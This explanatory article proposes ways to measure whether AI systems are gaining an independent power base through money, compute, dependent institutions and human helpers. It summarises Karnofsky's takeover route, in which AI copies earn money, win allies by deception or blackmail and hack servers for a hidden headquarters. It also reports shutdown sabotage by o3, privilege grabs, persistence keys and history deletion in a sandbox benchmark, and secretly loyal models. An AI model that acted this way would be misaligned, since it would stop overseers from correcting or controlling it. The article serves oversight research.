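# Indicators that an AI system is building an independent power base

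## What it would mean for an AI to have its own power base

An AI system would have an independent power base if it held resources, supporters or indispensable functions that its developer and the people who run it could not readily take back. The idea comes from writing on AI risk that asks how software, which has no body and runs on machines that other people own, could ever resist those people. It would need money, computers, and humans who act for it or refuse to do without it. An indicator is a trace of these things that an outsider can measure and that would be worrying if observed. Four indicators follow from that list: critical functions (services whose interruption would seriously harm an organisation or the public) that depend on a single model; money and computing power under the control of AI agents; users so attached to a model that they would resist losing it; and people who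 act in the world for an AI, whether it has paid, persuaded, deceived or threatened them.

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. It is essentially a very large file of numbers, which a developer produces at great expense and can then run in as many copies as its computers can handle. Thousands of copies can work at once on unrelated jobs for different customers. When the surrounding software lets a model act through tools, such as by sending an email, making a payment or renting a server, the result is an agent. The system's principal is the person or organisation it ought to act for. This may be the developer, a firm that has built a product on the model, or a user.

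Adding up an AI's holdings requires deciding what counts as one AI. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) notes that it is unclear how to individuate AI systems, and leaves open whether a large group of them would be many systems or many threads of one. For example, if a thousand copies each hold a thousand dollars, their money should be counted as a single holding of a million dollars if they act together, but as a thousand small holdings if they act separately.

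### Power, and what a base is

Writers on AI risk often use "power" in a broad sense taken from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Bales reports Carlsmith's definition as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Examples include money and control of technologies for computing or generating energy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". A system with power in this sense has more things it could do next.

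In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defines power differently: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Bales calls the earlier notion power-to and Dahl's power-over. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains power-to from the proceeds, and the patients gain some as well, so nobody need lose by it, whereas power-over always requires someone who is subject to it. An AI with a large power base would have power-to by definition, but it would not necessarily have power over anyone. Even if it did, that power might not be objectionable, since Bales discusses a view on which an AI that gets people to work for it by paying them does not dominate them.

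Dahl also supplies the word "base". The base of an actor's power consists of all the resources that the actor can exploit to affect what someone else does. A President's base with respect to a senator includes patronage, the veto, influence with voters and personal charm. The base is inert until the President uses it, through a promise or a threat for instance, and Dahl measures the amount of power by what that use changes:

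M = P(x | w) − P(x | not w)

Here w is the act of the powerful party and x is the response. In one of Dahl's illustrations, the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for it on national television and 0.1 if he does not, so M is 0.3. On this account, we can judge two actors' relative power from their bases only so far as the bases let us infer the responses. This limits what we can learn from the four indicators, which all count parts of a base. For example, a million dollars that an agent has left unspent in a wallet has not yet changed anyone's behaviour.

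Dahl confined the concept to relations among people. If we extend it to software, a power base is the resources, supporters and dependent institutions that an AI can use to get its way. A part of that base is independent if the AI would still have it after its principal withdrew permission, which one can test. An AI purchasing agent with a company card and a $50,000 limit controls a fair sum, but the firm can end that control with one call to the bank. If the same agent had the only copy of the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet, that call would not end its control of the wallet's funds.

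This definition does not mention motive, so a system could acquire a power base without seeking power, simply because many people found it useful. Carlsmith defines power-seeking as active efforts by an AI to gain and maintain power in ways its designers did not intend, because of some problem with its objectives. Whether advanced systems will seek power is disputed. The usual argument is that power helps with nearly any goal, so agents with nearly any goal will pursue it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an experiment in which game-playing agents earned points only for hiding or for finding each other, yet the hiders learned to seize movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers. The game had little else to seize, so this is weak evidence that AI systems would try to acquire resources such as money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that an agent may not pursue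 power even if power would raise its chance of reaching a goal, because its actions depend on all its goals together and agents do not always pursue one at the expense of the rest.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the argument that AI agents will tend to seek power. He doubts how much it predicts, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give without knowing its final goals. The prediction is sharper for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The ranking problem also makes some kinds of power hard to measure. Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so the amount a system holds means much the same whatever its goals are. A role in a hospital's admissions process would serve rather few goals, so its value to the system depends more on what those goals are.

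### Karnofsky's route to a base

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives the most explicit account of how AI systems could build a power base. Karnofsky sets motive aside and supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems with human-like ability in research and planning, and that these systems coordinate against humanity. He thinks they could win, even if they were no cleverer than people.

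Karnofsky's argument starts with the number of copies of an AI that could be run. He borrows a framework from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computation that a transformative AI would need. He assumes that such a system arrives around 2036, that training it takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The result depends on both figures, so a model that took ten times as much computation to run would give about thirty million copies.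 Karnofsky thinks the report's central estimates would make the number even larger.

The copies could then earn money, since each might have the skills of a scientist, a software engineer or a quantitative trader. They would use the money to buy or rent hardware to run more copies, while some of them researched ways to run still more on the same machines. Karnofsky declines to say how fast this would go, but he thinks it could end in a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

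Karnofsky concedes that if the AIs' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need property where nobody will switch them off, which he calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies could provide it, and the AIs might win them over by manipulation, deception, blackmail, or a sincere promise of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The allies would rent servers and acquire buildings in return for valuable inventions and instructions for making money. The AIs could also start without allies by exploiting security holes in a company's own servers and faking the outward signs of profitable work, so that the company houses the headquarters without knowing it.

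An AI could start with a modest site and expand it through ordinary purchases until attacking it looked as unattractive as attacking a small country does now. Karnofsky also thinks the danger would remain if people ran only a few such systems. One of them might still break into enough servers to copy itself, find a few allies, and look from outside like a group of people renting machines for a trading strategy.

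Karnofsky calls his account of how AIs could avoid shutdown "necessarily speculative", and its steps are not equally well supported. The population figure is calculated from stated assumptions, recruitment and concealment are sketches of what might work, and coordination among the AIs is assumed. The argument depends mostly on that coordination. Bales points out that an AI that used force would invite retaliation by humans with AI systems of their own, and that if several systems competed for power, people could ally with some against others. Peaceful trade might then be the AI's better option. Karnofsky argues that the balance-of-power objection fails if the AIs have goals different from ours and are willing to coordinate against us. He and Bales reason similarly but disagree about which side the other AIs would take.

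Two of the four indicators correspond to steps in this argument. Money and computing power under agents' control correspond to the earning step, and people who act for an AI correspond to the recruitment step. The other two, dependence and user attachment, support these steps by making an AI harder to shut down. Karnofsky expects humans to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, since that is profitable, and to build it into companies, vehicles and weapons. A great deal would then stop working if anyone withdrew it. User attachment is not a step in the essay. It is included here by inference, because it gives a developer a reason to leave a model running and because attached users might become the AI's allies.

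The headquarters would be hard to measure because it "would officially be human property". Land registers, cloud accounts and company filings would all show human names. A survey of assets held in an AI's name could find none even if the power base were complete, so a useful measure has to record who controls each asset as well as who owns it. Counting the people who act for an AI has a different weakness. Bales observes that a sufficiently capable AI would have little to gain from human labour, because it could do the work better itself. The count might therefore rise and then fall, and the fall would not show that the AI was losing power.

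### Losing influence to no one in particular

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without any AI system accumulating power. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they cannot function without human participation. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so they have to keep them reasonably content. The paper compares what might happen if AI replaced this participation to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can give their citizens less attention.

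If AI does the work more cheaply, each firm and ministry has good reason to hand over a little more, and those that hold back lose ground to those that do not. This can happen without any conspiracy. The paper suggests that a government might prefer AI administrators to human officials because, if it controls them successfully, they "do not form independent power bases" and do not take bribes. The absence of independent power bases would rule out Karnofsky's scenario, but here it gives governments another reason to hand work over to AI.

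Yet the same figures would rise in both cases. When a hospital hands its admissions to a model because the model is cheap, measured dependence goes up whether or not the model is planning anything. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics that include the scale of unsupervised AI spending, the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AIs, and the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and security forces. These closely resemble three of the four indicators. The fourth, people who act for an AI, features less in their account, though they do mention people who, out of self-interest, try to reduce the stigma against romance with AI agents. Someone counting the people who act for an AI could easily mistake these campaigners for recruits.

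The total holdings of AI systems are not enough to tell the two cases apart. In Karnofsky's account, the holdings are concentrated in one system or a coordinating group, and someone tries to hide them. In gradual disempowerment, they would be spread across many suppliers and held fairly openly, and any one principal could still revoke its arrangement if it were willing to fall behind its competitors.

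*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found that some users treated the assistant as an authority and others appeared to follow its complete scripts for personal decisions word for word. The potential for disempowerment also rose over time in its user-feedback data, for reasons that remain uncertain. Users who deferred to the assistant in these ways may have given up some of their own judgement, but it does not follow that a model has gained anything it could use.

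Critics doubt that the gradual process would continue undisturbed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios every feedback reinforces the risk, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise against AI as well as grow attached to it, so trends could branch or reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that people delegate all the time while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. Disempowerment would be permanent only if people lost their influence and never again had a realistic means to restore it. Both objections count against extrapolating directly from today's figures to a catastrophe. They are weaker objections to collecting the figures, since people need to notice a trend before they can organise against it.

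### Whose power the figures measure

A sceptic can accept everything so far and still argue that the numbers measure the power of companies, not of AI systems. The budget that an agent spends is its customer's money, and the servers belong to a cloud provider. A user who is attached to a model pays a subscription to its developer. A hospital that cannot work without a certain model depends on the supplier, and if anyone exploits that dependence it will be the supplier, when the contract is next renewed. On this view the model has no power of its own. Power over AI is certainly concentrated in companies. Jedlička describes leading AI research as under the control of seven large technology companies and a handful of others, backed by banks, venture capital and government agencies. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the existing debate often concerns power concentrated in a small group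 of humans, but they add the possibility that much of it might pass to the AI systems themselves.

The sceptic is right about an ordinary deployment, where someone can cancel the card and switch the agent off. But the figures are still relevant to Karnofsky's argument, which starts with corporate power. In his default scenario, a company runs the copies, puts them to work on research and keeps the profits, and everything the AIs later use begins as the company's property. The two readings also predict the same figures as long as the developer wants its model to run, spend and keep its users. Their predictions differ only when the developer, or whichever principal is in charge, tries to take something back.

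The sceptical reading would fail if the AI's holdings survived an attempt to take them away. Copies of the model would keep running after the developer had revoked access, with somebody still paying for the machines. Funds would keep moving when neither the developer nor the customer could move them. A person who kept renting servers for the model after its developer had told them to stop could hardly be working for the developer. Dependence and attachment are harder to judge. A hospital that refuses to give up a model its maker wants to retire is exercising its own power, and users who protest at a retirement may just like the product. The test, following Dahl's formula, is whether something the model did made the refusal or protest more likely.

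One confirmed case of an AI with its own power base would refute the claim that all AI power is corporate power, but not the claim that nearly all of it is. A power base is the AI's own only if no developer, operator, customer or thief can take it back. If a criminal gang steals a model and runs it on rented machines, the developer no longer controls the model, but the money it makes belongs to the gang.

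## Choosing what to count and testing whether it is independent

Deciding which holdings to add together is harder in practice than the example of a thousand copies suggests. A single job may involve many copies of one model, which hand parts of the work to other companies' models and stop running when they finish. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant improve the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a second company's model and a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI calls because something in the chain has connected the house to a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which system approved the connection or how many took part.

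### The unit of analysis

The choice of unit can greatly change the total. Suppose a shipping firm runs fifty agents on one developer's model, each with $2,000 to spend. Six of them regularly work with two agents at a port to plan and pay for shipments. The two port agents run on a competing developer's model and hold $5,000 each. All fifty of the firm's agents present themselves to customers as "Ada", a brisk and slightly formal clerk. A sister company uses the same character for twenty agents on a different model, with $1,000 each. Across all the first developer's customers, 10,000 copies of its model are running, and together they hold $15 million.

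| Unit | What it includes | Total held |
|---|---|---|
| One running agent | One of the fifty | $2,000 |
| A group of cooperating agents | Six at the firm and two at the port | $22,000 |
| A deployment | The firm's fifty agents | $100,000 |
| A persona | Every agent that appears as Ada | $120,000 |
| All copies of one set of weights | The model at every customer | $15,000,000 |

The largest total is 7,500 times the smallest, although nobody has moved a dollar. (The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a model.)

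A single agent is the easiest unit to record, since it usually has its own log and permissions, and a bank can freeze its account. But it may exist for only a few minutes. If reporting started at $10,000, an agent could also stay below the threshold by splitting its money among copies.

The best argument for counting cooperating agents together comes from Arbel and colleagues, who imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her assets before a court can seize them, so the law has to treat them as one. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the count must follow the structure of the agents' goals,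 and the same reasoning applies to counting holdings. But goals are hard to observe, and two copies of an AI system may behave alike while pursuing different ones. In practice, an analyst would have to infer which agents form a group from pooled funds, messages and joint plans.

Counting by deployment is useful because somebody is in charge of each deployment. The shipping firm has a contract, a budget and an off switch, so it can withdraw permission for its deployment. But this count misses the port's two agents, and would miss any larger arrangement that crossed company boundaries.

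The persona matters mainly for user attachment. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) discusses how people recognise a reply as typical of Anthropic's Claude without knowing which system produced it. The same character can appear in different systems, and a system's character can change. Loi suggests that users of AI companions may be attached to the character, even if it is unclear whether the same system is still behind it. His account is theoretical, and he accepts that controlled tests might find only a stereotype made of familiar phrases. The persona is a poor unit for counting money, because Ada's two sets of agents may have nothing in common except their manner.

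Counting all copies of the weights gives an upper limit for one model. The full set of copies is also the natural unit for dependence, since a developer that retires a model retires it everywhere, and a hidden flaw in the weights would be present in every copy. But this count can greatly overstate coordination, because one copy may be negotiating for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller.

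What a model treats as itself can vary, which makes it hard to use as the basis for counting. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on five conceptions of what "I" refers to: the weights, a single instance, the model family, a goal or a preference. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when instructed to let "the machine" rather than "yourself" be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when the researchers told them that this was their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend their self-concern to their copies.

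No single unit suits every indicator, so it makes sense to record each agent's holdings, along with its operator, model, persona and regular partners, and then add them up in several ways. For money and for people who act for an AI, the most relevant total is the one for the group of agents that cooperate, and the total for all agents running on the same weights is an upper limit. Dependence is better counted by model, and attachment by persona.

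### Three tests of a holding

Once the analyst has a total, the next step is to find out how much of it is independent. The three tests proposed here are this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard:

- Authorisation: did someone entitled to do so allow the AI to have this?
- Need: did the AI's assigned task require it?
- Survival: would the AI still have it if its principal withdrew permission?

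One of the shipping firm's agents pays for freight with its $2,000. A fraudster's bot persuades lonely people to send money, and has collected $80,000 in a wallet whose keys the fraudster also has. A third agent, which a company told to tidy up a database, has earned money from side jobs, used it to rent servers, and stored the only keys where no person can read them.

| System | Authorised? | Needed for the task? | Survives withdrawal? |
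|---|---|---|---|
| Company agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fraudster's bot | By the fraudster only | Yes, for the fraud | Not if the fraudster withdraws it |
| System acting for itself | No | No | Yes |

The fraudster's bot is harder to classify. Its victims never agreed to fund it, and the model's developer would presumably ban the account if it found out. The money would still be there after the ban, so an investigator who considered only what the developer could do would conclude that the bot had an independent holding. But the fraudster could still empty the wallet in a minute. The survival test therefore has to cover people who control the system without any right to, as it does for a stolen model.

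Authorisation also requires tracing an agent's actions to a person. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identification and compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. They distinguish it from "thick" identification, which tells AI agents apart by their goals. An investigator might establish that one firm was responsible for all eight agents in a group without knowing whether the agents shared a goal.

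Only the survival test determines whether a holding is independent. The other two tests help explain how it arose. If a customer deliberately gives an agent the sole keys to a wallet because the task requires it, the holding is authorised and needed, but it is also independent. If an agent starts ten unnecessary servers on its employer's account, that is evidence of a tendency to overreach, but the servers add nothing lasting to a power base because an administrator can delete them.

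The tests of authorisation and need are weakest where people give control away willingly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies are delegating their own research to agents, including the review of other agents' work. An agent that directs research with its employer's permission passes the authorisation test. It may also pass the need test, because waiting for human approval slows the work. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Neither test shows whether the company could take those decisions back once its staff no longer understood the research.

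A company can run the survival test as a drill by revoking an agent's credentials and recording what keeps running, what money still moves and how long recovery takes. Recovery time matters because a holding that takes three weeks to recover is effectively independent for those three weeks. A drill could still give false reassurance if the agent recognised it and cooperated only because it was a drill.

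### What SysAdmin measures

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) is a laboratory version of the need test. It puts language models in charge of a Linux computer inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits any damage. It defines power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires. The benchmark compares what the model takes with the minimum the task needs. In one task, the model has to create an account that lets an auditor read certain files. A model that also gives itself administrator rights without a password has taken more than it needed.

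That example falls under increased autonomy, one of the benchmark's five categories of behaviour. Self-preservation includes adding the model's own public key to the administrator account's accepted keys, so that it can always get back into the machine. Resource acquisition, the category closest to a holding, covers hoarding, collecting unnecessary data and diverting computing time from other programs. Environment modification means making unauthorised changes to the system or reinterpreting a task to justify more access. Strategic concealment, which affects whether anyone would find a holding, includes deleting the command history.

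The researchers tested seven models under four conditions. The baseline instructions contained no special pressure. A second version threatened the model with termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, a third warned that reviewers would look for shortcuts, and a fourth did both. Each model worked through ten tasks in a single conversation, and the researchers repeated this ten times per condition, for a total of 2,800 task attempts.

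Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the results from the command logs and the models' stated reasoning. The automated judges were too strict at first and tended to call any excessive action power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues revised their instructions, but the judge still flagged 51 tasks, of which human annotators found 11 harmless. They then corrected the rates with this formula:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

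Here θ is the corrected rate, p is the share of tasks that the judge flagged, q₀ is the share of harmless tasks that it correctly passed, and q₁ is the share of genuine cases that it caught. Over all the tasks, p is 51/2,800, or 1.82%. With q₀ at 0.996 and q₁ at 1, θ is 1.43%, which matches the 40 confirmed cases out of 2,800. By model, the corrected rates ranged from 0.00% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded 1.6%.

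The value of q₁ is less certain than it looks because the annotators checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had not flagged. They found no missed cases in the sample and assumed there were none in the rest. If the judge had missed 1% of the 2,749, there would be about 67 genuine cases instead of 40. As a positive control, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and persist despite termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. This is good evidence that the judge can detect blatant power-seeking by one model, but subtle cases may be harder to catch.

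Gemini 2.5 Pro's score also partly reflects confusion. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks, and it sometimes started on them without being asked and made up the requirements. The judge counted this as environment modification. It went beyond the assigned task, but it was hardly an attempt to gain anything.

The most relevant result for the survival test is one that Azarm and colleagues left out of the power-seeking rates. In some runs, they sent the model a security alert with an agreed code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Claude's stated reason was that the alert came as an ordinary user message and was probably from an impostor. The researchers had no way to send it a system message mid-conversation. A model that obeyed anyone who quoted the code would be easy to hijack, so such a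 refusal may be caution rather than a grab for control. A drill should therefore repeat a failed withdrawal through a channel the system has reason to trust.

### From a propensity to a holding

The SysAdmin rates measure a propensity, which is how often a system tends to behave in a certain way. A model's holdings also depend on how many tasks it performs, how much it takes each time, and whether anyone takes it back. Suppose a model performs a million tasks a day and overreaches in 1% of them. If administrators undo all 10,000 instances by the evening, it ends the day with nothing. Another model might never overreach and still control millions of dollars because its customers handed them over.

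The rates may also differ in other settings. Every task was Linux administration, with a limit of 25 turns (steps in the exchange between model and machine). Flagged behaviour occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer, and real deployments can run for weeks. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. The researchers looked for signs of this in the models' written reasoning, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down. Agents have also taken resources without permission outside sandboxes. An estimate of what agents actually hold has to start from those cases and from the accounts they control.

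### When an AI serves a hidden person

A holding that an AI system keeps after its permission is withdrawn may still belong to someone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve the institution that runs them while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though it could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary. If the institution revoked its permission and such a system kept its money and servers, the hidden beneficiary could still take them back with one instruction. An investigator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the system was acting for itself.

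In 2025 Forethought judged that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would be very difficult. It expected this to become easier as AI took over AI research, because fewer people would be watching and one loyal generation of models could make the next one loyal. People have since come to review very little of what AI agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that people read about 50 of them. According to the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train openly available models to have loyalties that audits based only on a model's behaviour miss.

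A summary of that paper, *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, distinguishes loyalties by how often they are active and how many kinds of action they cover. This affects what a count of holdings could reveal. A model always looking for ways to help its hidden principal might leave a trail of odd payments, whereas one that waited for a password would leave almost nothing until someone used it. The summary also says that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions in July 2025. xAI said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. So a model may favour someone without any plot or request from that person.

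There are ways to tell an AI that secretly serves a principal from one that pursues its own goals. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a loyal AI probably needs to hear from its principal and to check that the messages are genuine. Investigators could exploit this by posing as a suspected principal and watching how the AI responds. There are also fairly few plausible principals, so investigators could check them one by one. A loyal AI can draw on its principal's money, authority and legal protection, while an AI with its own goals has to pay or deceive the people who help it.

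However, the person who appears to be in charge may be wrong to think they are. Forethought considers the possibility that someone stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and later loses power to them. When a holding has survived withdrawal and no principal has been identified, the careful entry is "no principal found", which leaves open whether there is one.

### Criteria for a good indicator

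Each of the four indicators can be judged by its validity, observability, lead time and resistance to manipulation. This list is also a synthesis. The spread of AI agents inside AI companies provides convenient examples.

An indicator is valid if it rises and falls with the power base and is otherwise fairly steady. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase. This mostly measures who does the work rather than who has control, since people could still approve every change. They also cite the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This share is a closer measure of control, although people at the company still make the most consequential decisions.

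An indicator is observable if outsiders can get the figure, in the same form, from everyone concerned. At present companies disclose such figures voluntarily and irregularly, and each uses its own measures. OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. That ratio cannot be converted into Anthropic's percentage, so nobody can tell from the two figures which company has delegated more.

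Lead time is the interval between a warning and the point at which it is too late to act. A failed attempt to revoke an AI's holdings would be among the most valid signs of an independent power base, but it might come too late to do much about it. How often an indicator is measured also matters. Pistillo and colleagues say that AI companies expect agents to be developing their successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. An annual figure might be published only once or twice before then.

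How well a measure resists manipulation depends on who could distort it, whether the AI, its developer or a hidden principal. Models increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. Forethought adds that a hidden principal could tell a loyal model to underperform on tests. Third-party records are safer because an agent can falsify its own log more easily than a cloud provider's invoices, but the invoices show only whose name is on the account.

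## Measuring how far critical functions depend on one model

A measure of dependence on one model has to record how much critical work the model does and how long that work would take to move. If a hospital could move its admissions desk to another model over a weekend, its dependence on the current one would hardly matter, but if the move would take most of a year, the hospital would have a strong reason to keep the model running even after beginning to distrust it.

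### Computing the dependence share

The calculation starts from a list of critical functions. Banking has a usable definition of "critical" from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) counts an AI service as critical if losing it could significantly impair a financial institution's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. A system that decides which payments to block would probably qualify, but a chatbot that suggests wording for advertisements would not. Critical functions differ between firms and change over time, so the list needs regular revision.

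The analyst then finds the model behind each function, gives each function a weight for its importance, and adds up the weights for each model. Suppose a bank has five critical functions, all of which use AI, and buys each from a different vendor:

| Critical function | Weight | Vendor | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening payments for fraud | 20% | A | X |
| Helping customers locked out of their accounts | 20% | B | X |
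| Checking customers against sanctions lists | 20% | C | X |
| Assessing loan applications | 25% | D | Y |
| Preparing reports for the regulator | 15% | E | Z |

The bank's purchasing records list five suppliers, and the largest provides 25% of the critical work. But vendors A, B and C all resell access to model X, so 60% of the work would stop if X became unavailable. That 60% is the bank's dependence share, meaning the largest share of its critical work that relies on any one model.

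A concentration index takes the other models into account as well. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445

Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. It equals 1 if one model does everything and 1/n if n models do equal amounts. A value of 0.445 indicates about the same concentration as an even split among 2.2 models. If the analyst had looked only at the vendors, the index would have been 0.205, or nearly five equal suppliers. The dependence share is more direct for judging one model's power base, while the index is more useful for judging whether the bank has other models to turn to.

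The weights can change the result considerably. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in a survey of UK financial firms, but 53% of the high-materiality ones. An unweighted count would have understated the dependence on outside suppliers. The Financial Stability Board notes that authorities mostly rely on institutions' own assessments of what is critical. A firm that wants to look resilient could therefore give its riskiest functions low weights. A regulator could more easily check an estimate of the harm from each day of interruption.

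The choice of denominator also matters. In the example, every critical function uses AI. If half the bank's critical work used no AI, model X would do 30% of all critical work but still 60% of the work that uses AI. The 30% figure is the better guide to what the bank would lose without model X. The 60% figure would stay the same as the bank gave more of its work to AI, provided it divided the new work among models in the same proportions.

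Some functions use more than one model. Suppose fraud screening needs model Y to check X's answers, and stops if either model is missing. The function should then count in full towards both. Y's share rises from 25% to 45%, X's stays at 60%, and the three shares add up to 120%. The index then loses its usual meaning, but the dependence share is still easy to interpret. If Y could instead take over the screening immediately, the function would not depend on X, and X's share would fall to 40%.

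Figures for a whole sector may not show how exposed each firm is. If ten banks of equal size each rely entirely on a different model, the sector's concentration index is 0.1. The index is also 0.1 if every bank divides its work evenly among the same ten models. In the first case, losing one model stops all of one bank's critical work, while in the second it stops a tenth of the critical work at every bank. A regulator therefore needs figures for individual firms as well as for the sector.

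### Tracing a function to its model

The last column of the table is the hardest to fill in. A bank's contracts name its vendors, but a vendor may not say whose model it uses. The Financial Stability Board adds that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, so even a complete register of contracts would miss some of them. When firms modify a model they obtained from outside, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own. Two banks could therefore run slightly different versions of the same model while one of them reports no outside dependence.

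The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, published observations on good practice in October 2026. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), firms should map both their own use of AI and their exposure through service providers that may depend on AI tools. Mapping that indirect exposure is roughly what tracing through a reseller requires. However, the guidance creates no new regulatory expectations, and the accuracy of a firm's map depends on its vendors' answers.

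A correct map can also go out of date quickly. The Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium, where officials and industry members discuss AI in finance, discussed this problem in February 2026. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a repost of the official record, describes firms that have limited information about how models are designed, how their performance changes and when they will be updated. Vendors often make changes at short notice. A useful register would therefore record each model's version and the date someone last confirmed it. The Consortium is working with an industry taskforce to make the AI supply chain more transparent.

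The register needs separate columns for the model and for whoever controls access to it, because a firm can depend heavily on a model while depending little on any provider. This can happen with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Financial Stability Board points out that a firm can store such a model on its own machines, which reduces its dependence on any provider. But if a hundred banks download the same weights, they depend on that model as much as if they all rented it. The developer cannot cut them off, but any flaw in the weights is present at all hundred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that failures may become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure.

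Separate models may also fail together. The Financial Stability Board describes a supply chain with five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. Two competing models might run in the same company's data centres, so that one power failure stops both. In the bank's table, X, Y and Z would still look like three independent sources. Sharing infrastructure is a serious operational risk, but it does not give any of the three models a larger power base. An analyst studying both problems should calculate cloud dependence separately.

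### How long replacement takes

Replacement time is the time from when a model becomes unavailable until the function works acceptably without it, whether using another model, older software or people. Firms need to define "acceptably" in advance, for example as a maximum number of missed frauds per thousand payments, because under pressure they will be tempted to accept whatever they can get running.

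Recording how much critical work is still missing as time passes is more informative than averaging replacement times, which can be misleading. For example, the three functions that depend on model X might each make up 20% of the bank's critical work and take two days, three weeks and nine months to replace. The average is about 98 days, which is far from the figure for any of them. If the bank can work on all three at once, 60% of its critical work would be missing after a day, 40% after a week, and 20% from a month until the ninth month.

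Much of the time goes on choosing a substitute, connecting it to the bank's databases, rewriting the instructions, testing the results and perhaps satisfying a regulator. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026) summarises Bank of England and FCA publications on the "harness", the collection of tools, workflows, controls and data around a model. The publications concern cyber defence, where firms reported that the value they got depended more on the harness than on the model. A modular harness can make it easier to replace one tool with another, and a layer that coordinates several harnesses can reduce early dependence on a single model or vendor.

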